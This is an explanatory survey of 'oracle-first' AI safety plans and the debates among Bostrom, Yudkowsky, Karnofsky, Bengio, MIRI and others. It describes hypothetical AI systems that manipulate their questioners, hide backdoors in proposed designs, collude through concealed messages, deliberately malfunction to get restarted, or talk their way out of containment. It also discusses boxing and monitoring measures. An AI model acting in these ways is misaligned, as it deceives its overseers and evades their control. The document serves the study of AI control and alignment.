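# Oracle-first plans: using a question-answering superintelligence to prepare a handover to an aligned autonomous system

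## What an oracle-first plan proposes

In an oracle-first plan, developers would first build a very capable artificial intelligence that only answers questions. They would use its answers to learn how to make a more independent system safe, then either build that system or carry out a single act that makes the world stable. Nick Bostrom, Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and their critic Eliezer Yudkowsky worked out most of the idea between 2008 and 2014. It has since returned in several forms, including the Scientist AI that Yoshua Bengio's group proposed in 2025.

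AI companies are building systems that plan and act autonomously, but researchers still do not know how to set such a system's goals so that it avoids unwanted behaviour, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) write in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. An oracle-first plan would use a question-answering AI to help solve this problem before anyone launches a system powerful enough to make it fatal.

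### The terms

An *oracle* is an AI system that answers questions and takes no other action in the world. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) gives a similar definition. A pocket calculator is a very narrow oracle. Oracle-first plans need a general one that can answer questions about almost anything, including how to build other AI systems.

An *agent* chooses and carries out actions to reach goals. Bengio and colleagues argue that a system's degree of agency depends on how intelligent it is, how strongly it pursues goals and how wide a range of actions it can take. They give the example of a person with locked-in syndrome, who may be very intelligent but cannot act on the world. An oracle has nearly as little agency, because it can act only through the text of its answers.

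Writers disagree about what kind of system is behind that channel. *Superintelligence 15*, an online reading group's summary of part of Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, describes two possibilities, a tool with no goals of its own and a goal-seeking agent that people have confined to answering questions. Armstrong and O'Rourke's *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (2017) starts from the more worrying one, a potentially dangerous AI under restraint. Much of the later argument depends on which kind a team would get.

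*Alignment* is the property of an AI system that it reliably pursues what its designers or users intend. *Superintelligence* has several definitions. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a system more intelligent and cognitively capable than large organisations of humans, so an AI that only matched one brilliant scientist would not qualify. Bostrom sorted superintelligent systems partly by how long they act without asking for instructions. An *oracle* answers questions, a *genie* carries out one high-level command and then waits for the next, and a *sovereign* pursues its own long-range goals without waiting for instructions.

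### Four stages

Under an oracle-first plan, a research team that wants an aligned agent but does not know how to design one would first build a question-answering superintelligence. The team would ask it how to design the agent, turn its answers into a working system, and then hand over to that system.

In the building stage, the team trains a superintelligent oracle and restricts it. *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (Sarma and Hay, 2017) lists the usual restrictions. The team can isolate the hardware, give the system no physical means of acting, run it inside a simulated world, limit it to yes-or-no answers, and reset it after every question so that it cannot steer people through a long series of answers. Some of these restrictions make the oracle much less useful. A team that permits only yes-or-no answers can have the oracle check a design that people wrote, but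 would have to ask an enormous number of questions to get a new design from it. The team in this plan therefore allows long written answers.

Next, the team asks the oracle, in Bengio and colleagues' version, whether it is possible to design a superintelligent agent that is assuredly safe and, if so, how. They add other questions, such as whether the assurance can be strict or only probabilistic, and which experiments would separate the competing hypotheses. If the answer to the first question is a convincing no, the plan ends with the oracle as its only product. In our example the answer is yes, and the oracle returns a document with an architecture, a training procedure and an argument for why the resulting agent would do what people intend. The team reads it, asks for explanations and runs small trials.

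The *conversion step* is the point at which people use an oracle's answers to build or run an agent. Our team follows the document and trains the agent it describes. Another team might ask the oracle how to carry out a *pivotal act*, a single action, taken with AI help, that ends the period in which anyone could build a catastrophic AI. That team may never build an agent, but it would still use the oracle's answers to make a large change in the world.

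Conversion can also happen without a design document or new training. Bengio and colleagues describe how a bad actor could do it by asking the question-answering system how to reach some goal, following the answer, adding the resulting observations to the next question, and repeating. The loop has a goal, a memory (the growing question) and a way to act (whoever carries out the answers). A well-meaning team that asked its oracle every morning what to do next, and did it, would be running much the same loop. Bengio's group would design their own system to carry nothing over from one query to the next, but a user can still write the history into the next question. They propose guarding against deliberate misuse of this kind with automatic checks that block harmful answers, security around the system's use, and law and regulation.

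*Handover* means giving an agent authority that humans cannot easily take back. A team that has built an agent can instead keep it as a genie, with people approving each task, or switch it off and return to the oracle. If the team does hand over authority and the agent then decides for itself what to do, the agent is a sovereign.

### Why begin with an oracle

One reason to build the oracle first is that its job is easier to state. In *Re: Passive AI*, a message to a mailing list, Bostrom (2005) compared an instruction to print, in ten pages, the most accurate answer the system can find in five seconds using specified circuits and sources with an instruction to remake the world according to humanity's "extrapolated volition", roughly what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. A programmer can at least try to write down the first instruction's limits on time, materials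 and output. Bostrom made the comparison conditional on developers being able to specify rules against crude disasters, such as a system converting everything within reach into computing hardware to improve its answer.

An oracle also seems easier to contain. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) gives two reasons: a question-answering system affects the world only through its answers, and its designers can build it without long-term goals. But the answers can still influence the world. The same paper gives the example of asking for next week's price of a stock. Whoever learns the answer trades on it, so the forecast moves the price and may even be self-fulfilling. Our team would face this problem if it asked which agent design the field will adopt, since publishing the answer could determine which design is adopted. Armstrong and O'Rourke see a worse possibility,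 that most oracles would have a motive to gain control by manipulating their users. A long, persuasive document about how to build an agent would give such an oracle many opportunities to do this.

An oracle-first plan also gives the team time, because while the oracle only answers questions, the team can ask what would happen under several courses of action without launching anything it cannot recall. Bostrom thought it might be easier to persuade developers to ask a few wise questions first than to build a friendly world-changing AI straight away. How much time the team has depends on its rivals. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute, which combines better hardware, more spending and more efficient algorithms, grows about tenfold a year, and they call the figure conservative. On that trend, if a team stopped scaling to question its oracle, a rival with a tenth of its effective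 compute would catch up in about a year. Michael Wilson, whose message Bostrom was answering, thought the delay would also be threatened if the oracle were open to the public, because somebody would soon ask it how to build an agent for personal ends. He thought that sufficiently cautious researchers who kept their oracle secret would probably reduce the overall risk.

The remaining reason is the quality of the help an oracle might give. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom expected a superintelligence to do research more efficiently than humans can, and alignment is a research problem on which people have made slow progress unaided. Sarma and Hay state the usual version of this hope, that an oracle might let people bypass the immediate need to solve alignment and then help them design autonomous systems safely.

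Better answers help only if the team can recognise them. Mathematics is a favourable case. Genewein and colleagues cite a batch of hundreds of AI-written mathematical manuscripts from OpenAI, many of them formalised in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step of a proof. Such a proof is a *checkable answer*, one that people can verify without trusting the system that gave it. It is unclear how much of alignment can take this form. Arbital's *Oracle*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, considers a system that reports only whether a theorem has a proof in set theory. According to the entry, builders might make such a system safe, but nobody can see how to use it to save the world. Sarma and Hay are more hopeful, and suggest that mathematical oracles could help prove that parts of an AI system's software work as specified. For our team, that might cover the code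 of the agent's training procedure, but it would not show whether the procedure produces an agent with the right goals.

### Two questions about the plan

The plan may be circular. The team consults an oracle because it cannot yet build an aligned system, but it can rely on the answer only if the oracle is trustworthy, which looks like a form of alignment. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) reports a version of this objection, that building an oracle already requires some success with alignment because the oracle must be less helpful to an attacker than to a defender. Finding good answers also takes a powerful search through possible ones, and Yudkowsky argued in *Dreams of Friendliness* that a system needs goals to direct that search.

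Defenders can reply that the team needs something less than alignment, because a system might tell the truth about how agents work without wanting what is good for people. Bengio and colleagues, who take this view, would train a system to estimate how probable statements are, with no reward for pleasing anyone. They argue that people could then trust its advice on superintelligence in a way they could not trust an agent's. The plan therefore depends heavily on how much of alignment a system needs in order to answer honestly, and on how much of the answer the team can check for itself.

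Another option is to have machines do the checking. *Aligning Artificial Superintelligence via a Multi-Box Protocol* (2025) proposes that several superintelligences, each isolated from the outside world, check one another's proofs of alignment before any of them is released. The protocol assumes that superintelligences can align themselves by modifying their own workings. If full alignment were impossible, the protocol would run forever and release nothing.

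Even if the oracle is honest, moving from the oracle to an agent could bring back most of the danger of building an agent directly. According to *Superintelligence 15*, Bostrom thought that the ability to make a good oracle probably brings the ability to make a generally capable AI, and that oracles, genies and sovereigns can more or less emulate one another. The team ends up with an agent as powerful as the one it declined to build at the start, so the plan's value depends on how much the team has learned about designing it.

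A little arithmetic makes the comparison exact. Let *a* be the chance of catastrophe while the team builds and questions its oracle, *b* the chance of catastrophe from conversion onwards if the oracle period goes well, and *d* the chance if the team builds an agent at once. The oracle-first order is safer when

a + (1 − a) × b < d.

If, for illustration, building directly carries a 40 per cent risk and the oracle period carries a risk *a* of 10 per cent, the oracle-first plan is safer only if the risk from conversion and everything after it is below about 33 per cent. The oracle's advice therefore has to cut the original 40 per cent risk by more than a sixth. Any chance that a rival launches a dangerous agent during the delay also counts towards *a*, so the advice would have to reduce the later risk further.

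### Three errors that can enter at conversion

A wrong answer in the asking stage is only text, but at conversion it becomes part of an autonomous system, where it can cause failures that call for different safeguards.

The oracle may answer as well as it can and still get the design wrong. Bengio and colleagues compare the search for good theories to mapping the world's mountains with only an altimeter, where the searcher can't be sure of having found every mountain without visiting every spot. An oracle could recommend a training method because it never came across a decisive objection to it. Such a method might leave our team's agent with *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an AI learns a goal that matches the intended one throughout training and testing but departs from it in use. Small-scale trials, stated uncertainty and outside criticism all help against honest mistakes. A second copy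 of the same oracle helps less, because it may make the same mistakes.

An oracle with aims of its own may propose a deceptive design. Bengio and colleagues give the example of an untrusted AI that helps people build a supposedly safe superintelligence and proposes code with back doors that they cannot detect. *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (2020), which proposes that people practise with oracles that want them to fail, describes an adviser steering someone towards a bridge with a catastrophic and hard-to-detect flaw. Ordinary testing may catch honest mistakes, but it is a weak defence against a deceiver, which would put its flaw where it expected nobody to look. If several oracles inspect the design, they might collude, since AI agents can do so by hiding messages in innocent-looking text, a finding that the *Multi-Box Protocol* paper cites from earlier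 work.

Finally, even if the oracle is honest and its design is sound, the agent may pursue the wrong values because the team asked for the wrong thing. The team might request an agent that reliably carries out its operators' instructions, and the operators might turn out to be few, careless or self-interested. Or the team might write a description of human welfare that leaves something out, and the agent would satisfy the description as written. Bengio and colleagues compare writing a specification to drafting a law without loopholes. Tests and proofs offer little protection because they check the agent against its specification, and here the specification itself is wrong.

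The proposals treat that ambiguity in opposite ways. Under the *Multi-Box Protocol*, a proof should pass if it shows alignment under any one valid reading of the word, where a valid reading is one grounded in ordinary discussion of AI safety. The safety check that Bengio and colleagues propose estimates the chance that an action violates at least one plausible reading of the safety rules, and blocks the action if that chance is too high. Our team's agent could pass the Multi-Box test on a reading that nobody on the team had in mind. The Bengio check would catch more such cases, but it would also block many actions that the team would have wanted.

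## 2008 to 2014: the first proposals and the first objections

The early argument over oracles took place largely on blogs, between people who already knew one another's views. Most of the posts are on LessWrong, whose *Oracle AI* entry credits Bostrom with the name.

### Yudkowsky's objections in 2008

By August 2008, people had suggested an oracle to Eliezer Yudkowsky so often that he wrote out the usual conversation in *Dreams of Friendliness*. It begins with someone who proposes an oracle and says it would have no goals, so it would not need to be *Friendly*, Yudkowsky's word for an AI whose goals fit human values.

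Yudkowsky thought people overlook the goals that any search for good answers needs, because they imagine the machine's mind by looking at their own. Someone who glances at a watch and says "7:30" doesn't notice any desire, because a very capable brain and a well-made watch do the work unnoticed. A machine's builders have to supply everything that does this work, including ways for the machine to choose problem-solving strategies, gather information and improve its own code.

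A system that searches this hard can also satisfy a badly stated goal in ways nobody wanted. A naive oracle might fill the universe with tiny users who ask tiny questions that it can answer quickly. Programmers might tell it to affect the world only through its answers, but no physical object can obey that, since even a spinning hard drive exerts a slight gravitational pull on things outside the room. They would have to specify which effects count. People sort effects into categories that matter to them, and a superintelligence may sort them quite differently.

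Yudkowsky then considered the request on which an oracle-first plan depends, asking the oracle for the code of an AI that always does the right thing. He called an oracle that could answer this correctly "FAI-complete" (complete for Friendly AI), by analogy with "AI-complete" problems, which would take a full human-level AI to solve. Whoever built that oracle would already have solved the problem they wanted to ask about. He thought that clever proposals to hand the problem to an AI usually leave the original difficulty hidden in a middle step.

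Yudkowsky did not say that an oracle was impossible, and he wrote in the comments that he reconsidered the idea every year or so because Bostrom thought it might be important. Each time he asked how much safety an oracle would add. He concluded that people should call it a Friendly oracle, since its builders could skip none of the theory. Another commenter asked whether it would add two "bits" of safety to a theory that already gave fifty. If each bit halves the chance of disaster, fifty bits leave a chance of less than one in a quadrillion, and two more make no practical difference. If the theory gives only one bit, two more cut the chance of disaster from 50 to 12.5 per cent. An oracle would therefore help most where the theory is poor, but on Yudkowsky's view a team with a poor theory could not build a safe oracle either.

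One commenter under the post stated the oracle-first plan almost in full. The commenter thought the only reason to build a Friendly oracle was to ask it at once to review the plans for an unrestricted Friendly AI, correct them and explain features that their designers had not understood. A bug that would be fatal in the agent might be harmless in the oracle, which could then report it. Another commenter doubted that such an oracle could exist, because to be useful it would have to come closer to the right design than its builders could, but not be that design itself. This commenter also asked why an oracle that knew how to keep an AI's goals stable over the long term would not repair its own goals.

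A third commenter described how quickly an oracle's answers might lead to an agent. In the commenter's example, a farmer asks how to harvest grain more efficiently, and the oracle offers to write the program for a robot that will do it. Any answer that amounts to "run this code" could let the system act outside its box. To rule this out, a team would have to forbid questions about software, which would also prevent it from asking for an aligned agent.

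Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, described a more passive machine. It would take in data, update an enormous probability distribution and halt. People would then look up how likely one event was, given another. Legg thought the danger lay in what people did next, such as modifying the machine to collect its own data so that its predictions improved. Yudkowsky replied that a superintelligent predictor would have to run arbitrary programs to model the world. If someone asked it what a typical unfriendly AI would do, its model might contain a working copy of one, which could then try to influence whoever examined the results. Bengio's group proposed a similar predictor seventeen years later.

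### Karnofsky's tool

In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, explained in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* why he would not recommend donations to the institute, where Yudkowsky worked. He asked readers to imagine that 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked a formal argument for the safety of the institute's AI. Even then, he put the chance of catastrophe above 90 per cent. He quoted the cryptographer Wei Dai's observation that proofs of security often turn out to be wrong, or to rest on a bad definition of security, even after decades of work on how to do them. Above all, Karnofsky distrusted any complex plan without feedback along the way.

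Karnofsky's alternative to an agent was a *tool*. Google Maps, for example, scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the user can change the settings or ignore the advice. He described tools and agents as programs that differ in their last instruction. Both calculate which action *A* would maximise some parameter *P*, given a fixed data set *D*. The agent then carries out *A*, while the tool reports *A* to the user, along with its likely intermediate effects and other actions that score well. Karnofsky thought nearly all existing software worked like a tool, and that a general AI could too.

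He distinguished a tool from the oracles he had read about, which were either unfriendly AIs held in a box or AIs carefully designed to wish to be helpful. He thought that wish would be about as hard to design as Friendliness. A tool might misread a question, but it would have no wishes and so no reason to trick anybody.

Karnofsky expected a general tool to help so much with the problem of Friendly AI that earlier theory on the subject would become irrelevant. Researchers could see the tool's reasoning and use it to test any *utility function*, the formula by which an agent ranks outcomes, before giving it to an agent. Suppose a team writes a formula for human welfare, sets it as *P*, and asks for the highest-scoring action. If the tool displays a plan to sedate everyone, the team discards the formula and has lost little time. Karnofsky thought the institute's plan lacked this kind of feedback.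 However, the test covers only the situations in *D*, and an agent with the same formula would later meet others, including some it had created.

He also answered three objections he expected. One was that an AI that improves its own code must become an agent. He replied that developers could run a tool through a fixed number of improvement cycles and get a better tool at the end. He said a tool that needed more data could recommend collecting it and leave the decision to people. He argued that developers who would build agents anyway to get ahead of rivals would not slow down to apply Friendliness theory either, so the remedy for them was security.

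### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky replied in a post the same year. He first addressed the assumption that a tool would make his institute's work unnecessary. He argued that builders must give a system a model of the world and a way to find the user within that model, whether the system acts or advises. A team building a planning oracle, his name for Karnofsky's tool, would therefore need almost the same skills as a team building an agent. Leaving out self-improvement would remove only one part of the work.

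Yudkowsky's second argument was that the tool sounds safe only when described in English. Karnofsky had sketched it in a few lines of code: the program works out what the user wants, loops over all possible actions, predicts the outcome of each and reports the best. Yudkowsky identified four parts of this sketch that nobody knew how to build: the understanding of what the user wants, the model of the world, the planner and the explanation.

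No program can check every possible action, so the planner has to search selectively, and its answer depends partly on which plans that search finds easily. He used Rubik's Cube to show how much invention such a search can take. Researchers needed 15 years to prove that some positions require at least 20 moves, and another 15 to produce a program that solves every position in 20 or fewer. A planner that did better than people would have to do original computer science and write new code.

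Explaining a recommendation is no easier. If someone asks the chess computer Deep Blue why it recommends a move, the true answer is a search tree with billions of branches. An oracle might recommend a DNA sequence because the protein it encodes cures cancer, and biologists might be unable to confirm even that the protein folds as predicted. Limiting the system to plans people can understand creates a new problem, which Yudkowsky illustrated with a reader's example. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The system answers that death is certain and near, the patient commits suicide, and the forecast comes true at no cost. A system scored on how good the outcome is might instead tell a useful lie.

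Yudkowsky also denied that his institute had been negligent in not discussing tools. He argued that most leading researchers had not thought of them as the obvious solution, and that much software already acted without asking anyone. Computers reallocate memory, cars adjust their fuel mix and trading programs place orders within microseconds, because getting human approval would be more trouble than it was worth. AI companies have since built agents, as he would have expected, but that does not prove that they had to.

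His last argument was that the institute's kind of expertise would be needed either way, because choosing between an agent and a planning oracle requires understanding what each precaution gains. He also asked how anyone could know in advance that careful people would fail nine times in ten. He considered human values complicated but finite, and said he would be fairly relaxed if humanity had two hundred years and no penalty for a wrong guess. Karnofsky's tool was an attempt to approximate those conditions by reducing the harm from wrong guesses.

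The two continued in the comments, where Karnofsky tried to restate his proposal using AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical description of an ideal agent. Yudkowsky objected that AIXI predicts only the next 0 or 1 from its sensors, by combining a vast range of programs, and that nobody can tell whether a given program represents the world as atoms or as something else, so people would have no readable forecast to inspect. Karnofsky replied that Google Maps does not reason as people do either, yet engineers had made its results easy to read. Yudkowsky answered that the winning entry in a contest to improve Netflix's film recommendations had blended 107 algorithms, and that it would be much harder to find out why it recommended anything. Karnofsky suspected that its engineers had good ways of finding out, and the two did not settle the matter.

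### The people asking the questions

In *Thinking inside the box*, also from 2012, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom examine whether a superintelligence whose goals may be flawed would be easier to control if it were restricted to answering questions. They thought such a system might be safer than an unrestricted one but would still be dangerous. Karnofsky complained that they had simply assumed an agent in a box. But the assumption is a sensible precaution for a team that cannot yet tell whether its system has goals.

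LessWrong describes early work that proposed an architecture for an oracle, reviewed ways to measure its accuracy and considered which questions might be safe to ask. The work also discussed *utility indifference*, a way of adjusting a system's goals so that it gains nothing by influencing a particular event. These ideas help with the asking stage of an oracle-first plan. A team could measure accuracy with questions whose answers it already knows. A good score would be only weak evidence that the oracle's answer to the most important question is accurate, because a deceptive oracle would have good reason to answer the test questions correctly.

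Armstrong and his co-authors singled out the questioners' vulnerability to *social engineering*, in which an attacker gets past security by manipulating people instead of machines. Yudkowsky had made the same point in 2008, when he wrote that "human beings are not secure systems" even against other humans. He had also run role-plays, known as the AI-Box Experiment, in which he played a confined AI and tried to talk another person into releasing it. Bostrom later suggested a text-only channel, which would at least keep out emotive sounds and images. But he noted that people can learn from anything they observe about the machine. For example, an AI could break down on purpose, in whichever way made its designers most likely to restart it or build a successor with similar goals.

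People can also ask for the wrong thing without any prompting. One commenter on *Dreams of Friendliness* imagined a user asking how to take over the world and receiving a method that worked. Even a team that protects its oracle from theft has to decide who may question it, and that person may be ambitious or careless.

### Bostrom's comparison in 2014

Bostrom returned to these questions in chapter 10 of *Superintelligence*, where he compared oracles, genies, sovereigns and tools. He warned that oracles are less clearly the safest option than they first appear. An oracle that works perfectly gives its owner great power, which the owner may misuse. Both a genie and a sovereign could show users a preview of their planned actions, and the difference between the two is small. If a genie needs strong physical containment, its builders might do better to ask it for blueprints, which would make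 it an oracle. The reading-group summary, *Superintelligence 15*, also mentions the risk of depending on a single person, which a sovereign with good goals might reduce.

He was less enthusiastic about tools than Karnofsky was. He thought that giving a superintelligence an explicitly agent-like structure could make it more predictable, because its designers would know where its goals were stored and could inspect them. A tool that ran a powerful search for solutions might have no such place to inspect. This does not refute Karnofsky, who wanted a tool to display its scores and reasoning, but it means that removing the instruction to act may make a system harder to understand in other ways.

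Chapter 10 mostly treats the four as alternative approaches to control and does not set out a sequence for building them. In his 2005 message, Bostrom had presented the oracle as a first stage. The book leaves that route open, since an oracle that can supply blueprints can supply one for a sovereign. It also gives some reason not to stop at the oracle. Bostrom warned that if a project keeps its AI too weak to be dangerous, some other system may set off the intelligence explosion a little later. A project that kept its superintelligence as an oracle permanently would face the same problem unless it used the answers to restrain its rivals, which is the purpose of the pivotal acts that writers discussed from 2015.

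### The circularity objection

Yudkowsky's remark about FAI-complete oracles contains the circularity objection in brief. Set out in full, it goes like this:

1. The team does not know how to build an AI system that reliably pursues what the team intends.
2. The team cannot check for itself whether the oracle's design for an aligned agent would work, so it has to trust the oracle.
3. The team can trust the oracle only if the oracle reliably pursues what the team intends.
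4. Therefore the team must already be able to do what it is asking the oracle to explain.

Defenders of the plan have to accept some version of the claim that the team does not know how to build an aligned system, because that is the reason for having the plan. But the team may know enough to make a system answer questions tolerably well under close supervision without knowing enough to let it act alone for years. The commenter who thought that the same bug might be fatal in an agent and harmless in an oracle was relying on this difference. Yudkowsky replied that the two projects overlap heavily. Bostrom partly agreed, saying that anyone who could build an oracle to answer any question in ordinary language could probably also build an AI with a decent grasp of human intentions.

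Whether the team can check the design depends on what the oracle claims. Yudkowsky used Rubik's Cube to show how hard answers are to find, but some answers about the cube are easy to check. Anyone can confirm a 20-move solution by making the moves, whereas confirming that no position needs more than 20 moves took years of research. A claim that an agent will do what people intend in every situation is much more like the second kind. A team could check parts of the argument and run small trials, as Karnofsky wanted, and an oracle can be useful for those parts even if its goals are bad, as Bostrom saw. Somebody would still have to judge whether the parts together supported the conclusion.

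Asking the oracle to explain the rest also has a limit. *Superintelligence 15* considers a genie that describes the future it is about to create. The description has to be short, so the genie must choose which details to mention. It will point out a flaw if it suspects that people would object, but if it is unknowingly wrong about what they value, it may leave out the fatal detail. Even an entirely honest oracle would have the same difficulty describing an agent's design.

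Defenders of oracle-first plans can most easily attack the claim that an oracle must be aligned to be trusted. Yudkowsky was right that an oracle must understand the word "right" to say how to build an AI that does the right thing, but it could understand the word without having good values, as a historian can describe a religion accurately without believing in it. The team needs the oracle to report accurately, and accuracy may be easier to train and test than good values, since people can look up the answers to many questions.

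The next difficulty is honesty, which Yudkowsky showed in 2012 is hard to write down as a goal. A system that aims to make people's beliefs match reality can succeed by changing reality, as it did with the patient. An oracle with that goal could tell the team that no design the team was capable of building would be safe. The team might then give up, which would make the forecast correct. Legg's predictor avoids this problem if it only computes probabilities and halts, with no preference about what anyone does with them. Neither Legg nor Yudkowsky had a method for ensuring that a superintelligence worked this way, and researchers didn't propose formal methods until 2017.

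Yudkowsky also argued that even if the oracle is honest, the team has to know that it is. He accepted that people can build a machine that finds answers they do not have. Deep Blue's programmers could not have chosen its moves, but they could trust it because they understood exactly what kind of work it was doing. He did not see how anyone could write a program that would "knowably produce the correct answer" to a deep philosophical problem without already having that answer. Alignment is only partly a philosophical problem, so the comparison may be too strict. But a team that asked for a complete design would have to understand its oracle about as well as Deep Blue's programmers understood their search.

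With those changes the objection no longer proves that the plan is impossible. The team needs an oracle that is honest about one subject, and good reason to believe that it is. This may require less than full alignment, and it would be useful to know how much less. In 2012 Yudkowsky allowed that a planning oracle might turn out to be the best choice. He said he had thought a lot about what is gained when a human approves an AI's suggestion, but admitted that he had not made much progress on stating it precisely.

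## From 2015: a limited system, one stabilising act, and a long pause before any handover

From 2015 Yudkowsky and others set out a plan on Arbital that splits the alignment problem in two. A project would first build an AI that does particular tasks, and use it for one pivotal act. People would then deliberate for as long as they needed before deciding whether to build a sovereign, an AI that acts autonomously, and what it should aim at. The project would have to align its first system only well enough for one job, and could leave the harder question of what people ultimately value until nobody was racing to build AI.

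The first system could be an oracle, which Arbital counts as a kind of task system. Much of the dispute since then has been about whether any system safe enough to build first could do something large enough to stop the race.

### Goertzel's AI nanny

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed a forerunner of this plan in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011). He imagined a machine perhaps as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above apes, connected to worldwide surveillance and in control of a large force of robots. It would prevent people from developing technologies that threatened its work. Its programmers would strongly inhibit it from changing its goals or rapidly raising its own intelligence, and within 200 years it would have to cede control to a more intelligent AI. People would use the time to work out what that successor should be.

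Goertzel argued that nobody can halt technology, that destructive technology keeps getting cheaper, and that people are losing the ability to monitor it. He also thought a nanny would be much easier to build than an AI that keeps good goals while making itself vastly more intelligent. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon disputed this last point. According to the short encyclopedia entry *Nanny AI*, they suggested that building a safe nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of Friendly AI.

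Goertzel's own list of goals supports them. He wanted the nanny to avoid any action that a strong majority of humans would oppose if they knew about it in advance, and a machine can't follow that rule without a good model of what people care about. He conceded that nobody could specify the goals precisely, so he proposed making the nanny open to the suggestion that it was misreading them, though he admitted it might misread that instruction too. In a journal article the next year, *Should humanity build a global AI nanny to delay the singularity*, Goertzel (2012) also considered a nanny that would hold back superintelligence forever.

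### A system for limited tasks

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Karnofsky criticised in 2012 under its earlier name, asked much less of the first system than Goertzel did. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* describes a version of Bostrom's genie, an AGI (artificial general intelligence, a system able to do most kinds of intellectual work) whose orders are each limited in scope, so that it can finish them with bounded effort.

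Yudkowsky expected a limited system to be easier to make safe because it can ask its users questions before and during a task, and because it needs only enough power for the job, whereas a sovereign would presumably improve itself as far as it could. Its users also have less to explain. Telling a machine how to cure cancer without killing patients or causing other damage is hard, but it may be simpler than describing everything people value. Even so, Yudkowsky thought that building a limited system instead of a sovereign might only turn an impossibly difficult problem into an insanely difficult one.

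The users of a task system also hold unusual power for as long as they give it orders, so they are tempted to serve themselves throughout that time. The builders of a sovereign face this temptation mainly while they are designing it.

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, doubted in the comments that human orders added much safety. He compared a genie with a system that predicts what order its users would give, acts on that prediction, and only occasionally checks with them. He argued that this system should fail catastrophically only if it predicts badly or if the genie would have failed too. He added that the genie would be slow, because people would have to take part in every medium-term and long-term decision. If they needed help from other AI systems that also relied on people, the human effort could grow exponentially. Yudkowsky replied that predicting everything people want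 is probably much harder than teaching a system to make a burrito with few side effects and to report any large effects it expects. The two did not reach agreement. Christiano's objection about speed applies most strongly to an oracle, because people have to carry out everything it recommends.

### What counts as a pivotal act

Arbital defined a pivotal act as one that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*, a LessWrong post, explains why the definition is so demanding. Supporters of a project that turns out to matter less than they hoped are tempted to argue that it is still relevant because it adds something to a large pool of useful things, and the definition was meant to exclude such arguments.

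This definition is a little wider than the one used so far, because a pivotal act need not end the danger. One of Arbital's examples is a genie that scans the brains of human researchers and runs them as software at high speed. At 10,000 times normal speed, each researcher would live through about 27 years every day. They would still have to solve alignment, and might fail, but they would no longer have to hurry. But a delay of a few years counts as pivotal only if somebody has a plan to turn those years into a lasting solution.

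MIRI (2017) placed the pivotal act in a longer sequence by working backwards from a good long-run future. People need a stable period in which to improve their judgement and solve alignment for fully autonomous systems, so that they can choose that future well. That period can begin only after somebody ends the *acute risk period*, when an AGI could cause an existential catastrophe. Ending it requires a new technology, and MIRI thought the most likely way to get one soon enough was to have a task-based AGI automate a small set of science and engineering jobs. The AGI should have only the capabilities those jobs require, because each extra capability would make it harder to align.

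MIRI was describing the most probable way to succeed, not its own plans. It said the project building the AGI would need good security, trustworthy leaders and a long enough lead over its rivals to allow time for safety work. Its developers would also need to know what problem each part of the system was working on. MIRI did not think any existing project met all its criteria.

A pivotal act would stop rivals from overtaking an oracle-first team while people deliberate. But the team would have to stay ahead until it was ready to act, and the act itself would be risky.

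### The oracle that only proves theorems

If the first system is an oracle, the pivotal act has to come about through its answers. Yudkowsky's *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle* examines this in a dialogue between Alice, who thinks a question-answering AI is obviously safer, and Bob, who asks how much safer it is and what she would use it for.

Alice begins with a computer in a sealed chamber on the Moon, with one radio link to send back answers. Bob points out that the AI might learn to influence the flow of electrons in the computer, which the radio waves depend on. Alice runs the AI inside three layers of simulation and tells it nothing about its hardware. Bob says it could manipulate the people who read its answers, so Alice decides not to tell it about humans. Bob thinks it could work out a great deal from its own code. Alice then cuts the answers down to a few bits and fixes when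 they arrive. She would ask which of two policies was better for getting the world out of danger. Bob objects that an AI with bad goals would pick whichever policy led to a future with a hostile AI.

So Alice restricts the AI to proofs. People choose a theorem in advance, and the AI tries to prove it in Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory, the standard foundation of mathematics. A mechanical checker examines the proof, outputs 1 if it is valid and 0 if not, and is then destroyed with thermite, so nobody reads the proof. Bob agrees that this might be safe.

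This kind of oracle is safe because a 1 can be checked, and even a hostile AI can't obtain one for a theorem that has no proof. People learn much less from a 0, because the theorem may have no proof, or the AI may have failed to find one or chosen to withhold it. They should therefore act on a 1 and draw no conclusion from a 0. Even then, an AI that answered many questions could have some influence by choosing which theorems to leave unproved.

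Bob then tells Alice that her oracle is useless. It could settle whether the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem about prime numbers, has a proof, but he asks how that would save the world. She answers that it could advance mathematics by two hundred years. Bob says his own field would gain perhaps a week or a month, because its researchers rarely know exactly which theorem they want and spend most of their time thinking up theorems. When Alice suggests that the oracle could propose theorems too, such as the outline of a safe AI design with a proof about it, Bob worries that the outline would contain a hidden flaw that let the AI take over, since the oracle would again have a rich channel for influencing how people build AI.

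Bob's point still holds even though AI systems now write machine-checked proofs. An oracle-first team would most obviously want to prove that a certain program is an aligned superintelligence. To state that theorem, the team would need a mathematical definition of alignment and a program to test, and it was hoping to get both from the oracle.

### Strong answers and checkable answers

Yudkowsky generalised the point in *AGI Ruin*, his 2022 list of reasons for pessimism. He argued that people could not check any AI output that would be enough to save the world. An output simple enough for people to verify will not stop a rival from building a catastrophic AI a year later, and people will not be able to foresee everything that an output powerful enough to stop the rival would do.

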